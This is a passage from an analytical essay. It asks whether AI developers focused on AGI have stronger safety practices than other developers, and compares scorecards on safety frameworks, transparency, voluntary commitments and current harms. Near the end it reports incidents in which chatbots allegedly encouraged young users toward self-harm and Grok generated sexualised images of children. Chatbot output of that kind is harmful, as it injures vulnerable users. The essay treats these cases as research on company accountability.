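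Some early documents fit this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the stakes of its work would be much lower if the main risks turned out to be extensions of present ones, such as toxic output, deliberate misuse and job losses. It aimed its research mainly at the middle case, where catastrophe is possible but preventable. Saunders describes OpenAI's first framework as covering much the same catastrophic threats as its current one, plus persuasion.

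This evidence is indirect. A document about catastrophes will naturally list them, and none of the evidence shows that anyone moved a researcher away from work on ordinary harm. Work on AGI safety and work on ordinary harm also overlap. Anthropic includes reducing bias in its alignment research, and OpenAI named bias and job losses among the problems it hoped to learn about by releasing models gradually. If the same methods help with both, preparing for AGI might also reduce ordinary harm.

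The redirection view predicts that AGI-focused developers will prepare better for catastrophe than equally capable developers with other goals, but do worse on problems like discrimination, privacy and child safety. It also predicts that a developer that adopts the AGI goal will move people or money from work on ordinary harms to work on catastrophe. The view is wrong if AGI-focused developers do better on both kinds of harm, or worse on both.

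### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a clear difference between the groups might have nothing to do with AGI, because ordinary commercial pressure can also produce hasty releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms will deploy AI too early when being first to market is profitable, but may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Its commitment to AGI stayed the same while its ownership changed, which suggests that commercial pressure was the reason, although this was only a change to the wording of a mission statement. But if a company takes on impatient investors because AGI is so expensive to build, the resulting commercial pressure is one of the ways its focus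 on AGI affects safety.

Company size may affect safety in either direction. A rich company can probably afford more safety work. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each firm reduce the risk when there are few firms but increase it when there are many. Simply adjusting a comparison for company size could therefore mislead.

The capability of a developer's models probably shapes its safety practices more than a focus on AGI does. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, and researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. A developer may have no plan for a pause because its models are too weak to need one.

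Customers and the law can also make developers careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies don't race to the bottom because they face strict approval rules, legal liability, and patients and doctors who prefer medicines with a good record. AI users struggle to judge safety. A bank buying from Cohere can ask its supplier questions that a person chatting with ChatGPT can't, so a difference in safety practices between Cohere and OpenAI may reflect who their customers are. Law tends to hide such differences, as California's rule on safety frameworks may do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI now wants mandatory national safety requirements.

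Founders' beliefs may cause both the AGI goal and the safety work, and this is the hardest explanation to exclude. Amodei was already working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Someone convinced that AI will soon be immensely powerful may found a company to build it and hire safety researchers for the same reason. In that case, a change of goal alone wouldn't change how careful a company is, whether IBM adopted the AGI goal or Anthropic dropped it. The best way to separate the effect of the goal from that of leaders' beliefs is to study companies that changed their goal but kept their leaders. There are at least two such cases, Meta and Microsoft, which both took up superintelligence in 2025 under their existing chief executives.

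## Comparing developers on preparation for catastrophic risk

If expecting AGI makes developers careful, those that aim for it should be better prepared for a catastrophe than those that don't. Researchers have graded developers' preparation several times since 2017, but the earliest surveys can't be used to test this prediction because they covered only projects that were trying to build AGI.

### AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

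The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation, surveyed AGI projects twice. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, mostly at universities and companies. The stated goal of university projects tended to be advancing knowledge, while that of company projects tended to be benefiting humanity. Company projects were also more likely to be working on safety.

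Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72 projects under way. They used websites, papers and press coverage to judge how each project dealt with AGI safety. They rated 18 projects "active" because they had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, 12 "moderate" because they acknowledged the problem without such efforts, and 4 "dismissive" because they argued that the concern was misguided. The other 38 had published too little for a judgement. The combined share of active and moderate projects had hardly changed in three years. It was 42% in 2020, compared with 39% of the 70 projects that the team could by then trace back to 2017.

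The team also recorded each project's stated goals. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, such as ending poverty or disease, 11 were active or moderate on safety, compared with only 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. If just two more of the intellectual projects had acknowledged the problem, the two shares would have been almost equal. People who want AGI to change the world may think more about how it might do harm, but the difference may instead come from the workplace, since the humanitarian projects were mostly at companies and the intellectual ones mostly at universities. Stated goals are also a poor guide to motives, as at most three of the 45 projects at for-profit companies gave profit as a goal.

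Every project that Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed was pursuing AGI, so they could compare projects with different reasons for building it, but couldn't compare projects that were pursuing AGI with projects that weren't. They searched Amazon, Alibaba, Apple, Intel and three other large technology companies for AGI projects, found none, and so didn't rate those companies' safety work. More than half of the surveyed projects had no public position on safety, so wanting to build AGI was not enough to make a project take one. However, many of these projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby.

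### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

Researchers could compare AGI-focused developers with others once companies like Cohere and NVIDIA had also published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit.

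They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four dimensions that count equally:

- Risk identification is how a developer finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has yet thought of.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment is what safeguards it will use and how it will check that they work.
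- Risk governance is who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial answer, and up to 100% for a full one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion asks the developer to state the most risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" are too vague. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

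The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The team describes its benchmark as aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean a company is reckless. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that the demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. None of the twelve companies describes a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and only Anthropic documents a role similar to chief risk officer.

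To test the effect of a focus on AGI, this section divides the twelve developers into two groups of six. The AGI group contains Anthropic; OpenAI; Google DeepMind; Magic; Meta, which declared superintelligence a goal in July 2025; and xAI, whose status is unsettled. The comparison group contains G42, Amazon, NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere and Microsoft, which set up its superintelligence team only in November 2025. The table gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues and the average for each group.

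| Developer | Group | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | AGI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Comparison | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | AGI | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | Comparison | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
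| Amazon | Comparison | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | AGI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Comparison | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | AGI | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Comparison | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | Comparison | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| **AGI group average** | | **22.5%** | **22.8%** | **22.0%** | **23.2%** | **22.7%** |
| **Comparison group average** | | **15.7%** | **10.5%** | **11.7%** | **18.2%** | **21.8%** |

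Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The table does not reflect either change.

### Two companies make most of the difference

The AGI group's average score is 6.8 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. The medians are closer, at 20.5% for the AGI group and 17% for the comparison group. Scores vary much more within each group than between them, ranging from 11% to 34% in the AGI group and from 8% to 24% in the comparison group. Six companies picked at random from the twelve would lead the other six by at least 6.8 points about 9% of the time (in 81 of the 924 possible selections), so the gap could be due to chance.

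Several of the classifications are debatable, so the comparison should be repeated with different ones. Amazon has a group with AGI in its name and Microsoft now has a superintelligence team, so both could arguably be counted among the AGI-focused developers. G42 could arguably be excluded, because SaferAI helped write its framework and then gave it the third-highest score.

| Change to the groups | AGI group average | Comparison group average | Gap in averages | Gap in medians |
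|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 15.7% | 6.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Microsoft and Amazon join the AGI group | 21.4% | 14.5% | 6.9 points | 6 points |
| G42 is left out | 22.5% | 14.0% | 8.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Meta and xAI join the comparison group | 24.5% | 16.4% | 8.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are left out | 17.0% | 15.7% | 1.3 points | 1 point |

The AGI group still leads under every debatable reclassification in the table, but its lead nearly disappears without Anthropic and OpenAI, its two clearest members. The scores therefore show that these two companies have written more thorough frameworks than anyone else, but not that a focus on AGI usually leads to a thorough framework.

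Comparing similar companies gives much the same result. Among developers with the resources of a huge technology company, Google DeepMind and Meta average 20.5%, while Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA average 17.3%. Magic, a much smaller developer, scored 11%, close to Naver's 10% and Cohere's 8%. These differences favour the AGI group, but they are only two or three points, and reading a few ambiguous sentences differently could erase them. The comparison group has no independent company with models as strong as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so scores from these twelve companies can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI scored high because of their purpose or for some other reason.

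G42's score suggests that expert help is another explanation. G42's main aim is national AI capacity, but after working with a specialist non-profit it scored 38% on governance, second only to Anthropic. Knowing what a good framework contains may therefore matter as much as wanting to build AGI. SaferAI's researchers may also have rated G42's framework highly because it followed their own advice.

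### AGI developers say more about the dangers

The difference between the groups varies by category, which the overall scores do not show. The AGI group averages 22.8% on risk identification, more than twice the comparison group's 10.5%. Its score on risk analysis and evaluation is nearly twice the comparison group's. The groups are almost level on governance, though the comparison group has the higher median (22.5% against 15.5%).

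Five of the six AGI developers, all except Magic, score higher than every company in the comparison group on both identification and analysis. The AGI developers still lead without Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four average 19.8% on identification, against 10.5% for the comparison group, and 20.8% on analysis, against 11.7%. But these four do worse than the comparison group on treatment (15% against 18.2%) and much worse on governance (13% against 21.8%).

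Most AGI developers describe possible catastrophes better than other companies do, without committing to stronger safeguards or oversight. xAI is the extreme case, scoring 22% on identifying risks and 5% on treating them. Stelling and colleagues single out Meta and xAI for publishing concrete scenarios of how a disaster could happen, and Meta also traces the causal steps that could lead to each one.

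This is roughly what one would expect if people who think AGI is coming spend more time imagining how it could go wrong. Some of them may also need to explain the danger to investors, recruits and governments. That concern doesn't necessarily lead to a rule that can stop a release, since such a rule costs money and limits what executives can do. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon may do comparatively well on governance because they already have audit and compliance departments, which can support a framework whether or not its writers expect AGI. That explanation is a guess, and the dimension scores have the same small sample as the overall ones.

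The choice of criteria also contributes to the pattern. SaferAI's suggested risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. A developer that expects AGI is likely to have thought about all of these, but a company selling document search to banks may have had no reason to. Cohere considered nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that copies itself, but left them out because it found the research on them too immature. It still scored no more than 10% on the criterion about justifying such exclusions. Cohere's decision reflects a judgement about which dangers are real, even if one finds its reasoning poor.

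The scores can be used to compare how well companies have prepared for a catastrophe on paper, but they measure little of the work on discrimination, privacy or other everyday harms. A company could improve its score by moving researchers from those problems to bioweapons risks. The lead on identification is therefore consistent with both the claim that a focus on AGI strengthens safety work and the claim that it redirects that work.

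### The AI Safety Index

A framework is only one part of preparing for a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, many of which concern what companies do rather than what they promise. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven experts in AI and AI governance then graded the companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores into an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

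Three of the domains concern preparation for catastrophic risk. The risk assessment domain covers the tests companies have run on their current best models. The safety frameworks domain covers the same four dimensions as SaferAI's study. The existential safety domain covers technical research, monitoring of AI inside the company, support for outside researchers, and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The overall grade also includes present-day harms, governance and openness.

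| Developer | Class, December 2026 | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI-focused | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | AGI-focused | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | AGI-focused | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | Mixed | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Unsettled | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Mixed | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
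| xAI | Unsettled | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | AGI-focused (provisional) | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Other goals (provisional) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

This result appears to strongly support the view that a focus on AGI strengthens safety practice. The top three companies are all AGI-focused, while Mistral, at the bottom, sells models to businesses and governments. (OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its table.) The panel also found that Mistral's leaders persistently play down the risks of frontier AI, so its low ranking is what one would expect of a developer that doesn't foresee a catastrophe.

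But the index has only one developer with other goals. The institute mainly chose the companies with the most capable models, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. That is a sensible way to choose companies to worry about, but it leaves out Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA, the companies that would make a comparison possible. DeepSeek, which presents itself as an AGI research company, scored only 0.14 above Mistral but 2.19 below Anthropic. If xAI also counts as AGI-focused, three of the five AGI-focused developers got a C or C+ and the other two failed.

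The grades for actual testing are similarly uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. All three test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside testers and pay people who report flaws. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai. Even the leaders had serious gaps. None of the nine developers had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model made people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model broadly inside the company for some period before outside testers finished their work. Such testing comes too late if the main danger comes from a powerful model before its release.

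### Who prepares for losing control

No AGI-focused developer received more than a D+ in the existential safety domain, which covers the danger these developers often say they will handle better than others would. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which earned their grades through research and help for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

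Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers of the previous edition found it "kind of jarring" that companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it. He blamed weak regulation for letting competition override caution. The grades can't confirm or refute his explanation. But DeepSeek and Meta both declared AGI or superintelligence as a goal and still got an F, so declaring that goal is not enough to make a company prepare for it.

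Still, the only companies to get more than an F are all clearly AGI-focused. This supports the narrower idea that expecting AGI is necessary, or at least very helpful, for serious work on the risk of losing control of it. But the domain is meant to assess whether companies *developing AGI* have credible strategies, so it is an odd test for a company that doesn't intend to develop it. Mistral's F may mean that the company ignores a danger it is helping to create, or that it doesn't think its models could ever pose that danger.

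A company can also do more safety work than its competitors and still not be safe enough. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, the best-prepared companies also need preparation most, and Anthropic, with a D+, could still pose far more danger than a company with an F and weaker models. The index grades companies against absolute standards, but an average across six domains can't show whether a company's precautions are keeping up with its models.

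### How far to trust the rankings

The top three developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* have stayed in the same order: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76 respectively in the summer 2025 edition, and 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08 in the winter edition that December. All three scores fell very slightly in 2026, when the panel also criticised these companies for weakening their commitments to pause.

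Scores further down are less dependable. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47, all within a year and without the company ever publishing a safety framework. Some of this may reflect real changes at the company, but the indicators, the panel and the evidence also changed between editions. A half-point difference between two companies near the bottom is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

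Cooperating with the institute also affects a company's score. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire in 2026, and they took the top five places. xAI had answered in the past but did not in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may make a company look more careful than an equally careful one that does not answer. The Chinese companies' poor scores are particularly hard to interpret, because Chinese developers rely more on government rules and standards and publish fewer voluntary commitments. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this problem.

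Not all of the index's choices favour AGI-focused developers. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. A company whose purpose is to build superintelligence would find that call difficult to sign. But this is only one of ten indicators in the openness domain, and it probably does little to offset the advantage such companies have in the existential safety domain.

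AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers Microsoft, which the index leaves out. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Microsoft, which was not yet focused on AGI, matched xAI and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek. On support for safety research, Microsoft scored 15%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek and 0% for xAI. The top-scoring companies are again AGI-focused, but among the lower scorers, that focus makes no visible difference.

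These three scorecards share some evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. The Future of Life Institute's index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's record of research for part of its domain on existential safety, although its reviewers decided the grades themselves. Where the scorecards measure different things, they sometimes disagree. SaferAI placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch and the index also gave credit for work outside the frameworks, such as research and published test results.

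### Missing companies and unkept promises

Another weakness of SaferAI's comparison is that it covers only companies that published a framework. It leaves out six that promised one in Seoul but had not produced it when the study was written, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had neither promised nor published one, are also missing, as is Safe Superintelligence.

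Giving the missing companies a score of zero doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends too much on which companies are added. If DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence join the AGI group and Mistral joins the comparison group, all with zeros, the gap halves to 3.4 points. But IBM, Writer and AI21 are also missing from METR's list of published frameworks, and adding them to the comparison group with zeros widens the gap to 7.5 points. Nobody has a principled list of all the companies that ought to have a framework. A company with small models might reasonably go without one, as might a company that hasn't released anything yet.

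A company's published framework may not describe what it does. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share test results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. In ratings based on frameworks, a company with careful engineers and a short policy will score worse than one with a long policy that nobody follows. SaferAI's criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one so high that no model would reach it until too late. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so companies have a reason both to keep their commitments and to make fewer of them.

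## Comparing developers on openness, kept promises and harm to users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the scorecards on catastrophic risk, but these mostly cover dangers that worry people who expect AGI. A government official may care more about whether a company keeps its promises, and a parent may want a chatbot that won't encourage a teenager to self-harm. If AGI-focused developers also lead on these measures, they are probably careful about safety in general, not just about catastrophe. If they fall behind, they may be neglecting other kinds of safety.

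### IBM's lead on openness

AGI-focused developers compare worst with other developers on openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could then dispute their scores.

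In the table, "businesses" means that a company offers its model only through an interface for software developers, and "consumers" means that it offers the model only through a mobile app. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers wrote the other six.

| Developer | Class | Customers | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Other goals | Businesses | Company | 95 |
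| Writer | Other goals | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 | Other goals | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | AGI-focused | Both | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | AGI-focused (DeepMind) | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Other goals | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | AGI-focused | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | AGI-focused (provisional) | Both | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Mixed | Consumers | Company | 31 |
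| Alibaba | Mixed | Both | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Other goals | Both | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not classified | Consumers | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Unsettled | Both | Researchers | 14 |

The four AGI-focused developers average 38.5 points, and the five with other goals average 58. The medians are further apart, at 38 and 66. This reverses the result for safety frameworks. Leaving out IBM cuts the gap in averages to about ten points, while adding Meta, Alibaba and xAI to the AGI group widens it to 26. The sample is small, though. Four companies picked at random from the nine would trail the other five by at least the original gap about 11% of the time (14 of 126 possible selections).

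Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all score in the middle of the index, between 31 and 46. They are the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced AI. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon's score almost equals the AGI group's average, and it received the same mark as Google on 82 of the 100 indicators. Being a large technology company may therefore affect openness more than wanting to build AGI does.

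### Whether business customers explain the gap

The top three companies all sell to businesses, and pressure from those customers is a simple alternative explanation for their high scores. Customers that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they may ask where the training data came from. The four business suppliers average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven companies that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two that serve consumers.

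Among the seven developers that serve both consumers and businesses, the AGI-focused ones average 38.5, while the other three, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, average 19. So the AGI group no longer trails when compared with companies that have similar customers. The same comparison can't be made among companies that sell only to businesses, because none of those in the index is AGI-focused.

Privacy rules are further evidence because they differ between customers of the same company. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI trains its models on consumers' conversations by default but not on enterprise customers' conversations. Google and Mistral also make exceptions for some business or paying customers. OpenAI's focus on AGI is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from who is paying and what they can demand.

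But business customers can't be the whole explanation. In the index's first edition, in 2023, AI21 scored 25 and Amazon 12, which put both near the bottom. Their average rose from about 19 that year to 53 in 2025, while the average for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was 41 in both years. The researchers replaced or changed most of the indicators between those editions, so the sizes of these changes are unreliable. Still, a comparison made in 2023 would have favoured the AGI-focused developers.

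The choice of companies also favours business suppliers. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that declined. One company replied that such transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to enterprises. The researchers wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to omit, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A business supplier with little to disclose could therefore avoid a score by declining, but Anthropic could not.

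As with the AI Safety Index, taking part raises a company's score. Reports written by companies average 54 points, compared with 25 for those written by the researchers. IBM followed the researchers' sample answers closely, so some of its lead may come from taking the exercise seriously. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report that year, down from 74% a year earlier. As participation falls, the companies that volunteer become less typical of those with goals other than AGI.

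### Openness about training data is not safety

Publishing training data lets outsiders look for pirated books or missing languages, but it doesn't make a model harder to misuse. IBM is the only company in the index that described its data well enough for others to replicate it and also gave outsiders access to it, yet an equally open model could still help someone build a weapon. The table therefore breaks down the overall score, showing the average share of points that each group earned on five topics.

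| Topic | AGI-focused | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 21% | 53% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 14% | 47% |
| Risks and tests for them | 40% | 48% |
| Safeguards for the model | 55% | 52% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 71% |

The AGI group is far less open than the other group about data and computing power, but about as open about risks and safeguards. If IBM is left out of the other group, the AGI group is more open about both risks and safeguards. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release: Anthropic and OpenAI from the AGI group, and IBM and AI21 from the other. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

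The AGI group trails on monitoring, a safety category that includes rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, and procedures for reporting security failures and misuse. DeepSeek's score of zero accounts for part of the gap, but the other three companies in the group still average 57%, compared with 71% for companies with other goals.

One would expect companies racing to AGI to keep their computing power secret, since the figures could help a rival. Google told the researchers that such numbers might reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. But any company with an expensive product could make the same argument, and copyright lawsuits give all of them a reason to keep quiet about data. IBM also has less to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million.

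### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to red-team their own models, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also agreed to label AI-generated images and sound, report on their models' limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

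Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest. A zero means the team found too little public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit for it.

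| Developer | Class, December 2026 | Overall | Red-teaming | Research on risks to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI-focused | 83% | 100% | 75% |
| Anthropic | AGI-focused | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Google | AGI-focused (DeepMind) | 77% | 67% | 100% |
| Microsoft | Mixed | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Amazon | Other goals | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | Mixed | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| IBM | Other goals | 53% | 0% | 50% |
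| NVIDIA | Other goals | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Salesforce | Not classified | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Palantir | Not classified | 47% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | Other goals | 43% | 33% | 50% |
| Scale AI | Not classified | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| Adobe | Not classified | 37% | 0% | 25% |
| Inflection | Not classified | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| Stability AI | Not classified | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| Apple | Not classified | 13% | 0% | 50% |

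The three AGI-focused developers rank in the top three and average 80%, compared with 47% for the other 13. Much of this gap has to do with the companies' size and role, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that AGI-focused developers are better at keeping promises. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta average 69%, though neither Microsoft nor Meta had adopted superintelligence as a goal when the team scored them. That leaves a gap of 11 points, or about three of the 30 indicators.

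The promises also suit some signatories better than others, because they concern powerful generative models. Wang and colleagues note that some of the companies largely don't develop models at all. At least ten of the 16 had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights, which is worrying at Meta but matters less at a company with no valuable weights to steal. The poor fit also raised some scores. Most companies received full marks for labelling images and sound, many of them because they didn't make any.

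Some points were easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step because the promise to "protect children" was so vague. They cite an earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, which relied on companies' own answers. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, but it covered only the first seven signatories, leaving out firms like IBM and Adobe.

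IBM's results show why openness and safety need separate scores. IBM earned more of the points for public reporting than OpenAI (86% to 71%), but it earned none for red-teaming, while OpenAI earned all of them. IBM has since improved, and by the 2025 transparency index it was the only company to publish risk tests of its model that outsiders could repeat.

### Harm to users

A company can keep all these promises and still sell a product that hurts people. The Future of Life Institute grades each of the nine companies in its 2026 index on current harms, using nine indicators. Four are sets of safety tests, and the others cover watermarking, privacy, protection against users who remove safeguards, serious incidents and military use. The table includes results from two of these tests, both developed at Stanford and scored from 0 to 1. HELM Safety checks for problems such as violent content,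 fraud and discrimination, while AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse.

| Developer | Class | Current harms | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI-focused | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | AGI-focused | C | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI-focused | C | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Z.ai | Unsettled | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba | Mixed | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 |
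| Meta | Mixed | D- | – | – |
| DeepSeek | AGI-focused (provisional) | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| xAI | Unsettled | F | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Other goals (provisional) | F | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The same three companies lead, but by less than they do on catastrophic risk. Alibaba has the best result on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench, and both received an F for existential safety. Mistral is again the only developer with goals other than AGI, so the grades can't be used to compare AGI-focused developers with others.

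Test results also provide little information about what happens to people in long, private conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that the company deliberately removed safeguards. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the conversations of an 18-year-old in Canada as a sign of imminent danger. OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Altman apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

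Google and the start-up Character.AI settled five lawsuits in 2026 over chatbots that allegedly drove young people to harm themselves. Google says Character.AI is a separate company that ran its own models. Google faces another suit over the suicide of a 36-year-old man who had come to believe he was in a romantic relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

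At Meta and xAI, the main incidents involve children. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Court filings in the case alleged that Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic chatbots, but Meta said the filings distorted what happened. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. xAI first blamed users and then announced restrictions, but reporters found that these didn't cover the separate Grok app.

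Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its coding tool against about thirty targets and broke into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts and published a report. Press reports also connected Claude with the targeting of an Iranian school in a US strike that killed more than a hundred people, most of them young girls. By June 2026 Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this. It had earlier refused to accept a Pentagon contract without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, at considerable cost to its government business.

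These cases are a poor basis for ranking companies. Several are unproven allegations, and a widely used chatbot will be involved in more tragedies than a little-used one with worse safeguards. Nobody has published rates of harm per user. Mistral's F is based more on its test results than on known injuries, since the only incident listed for it is the theft of its own code.

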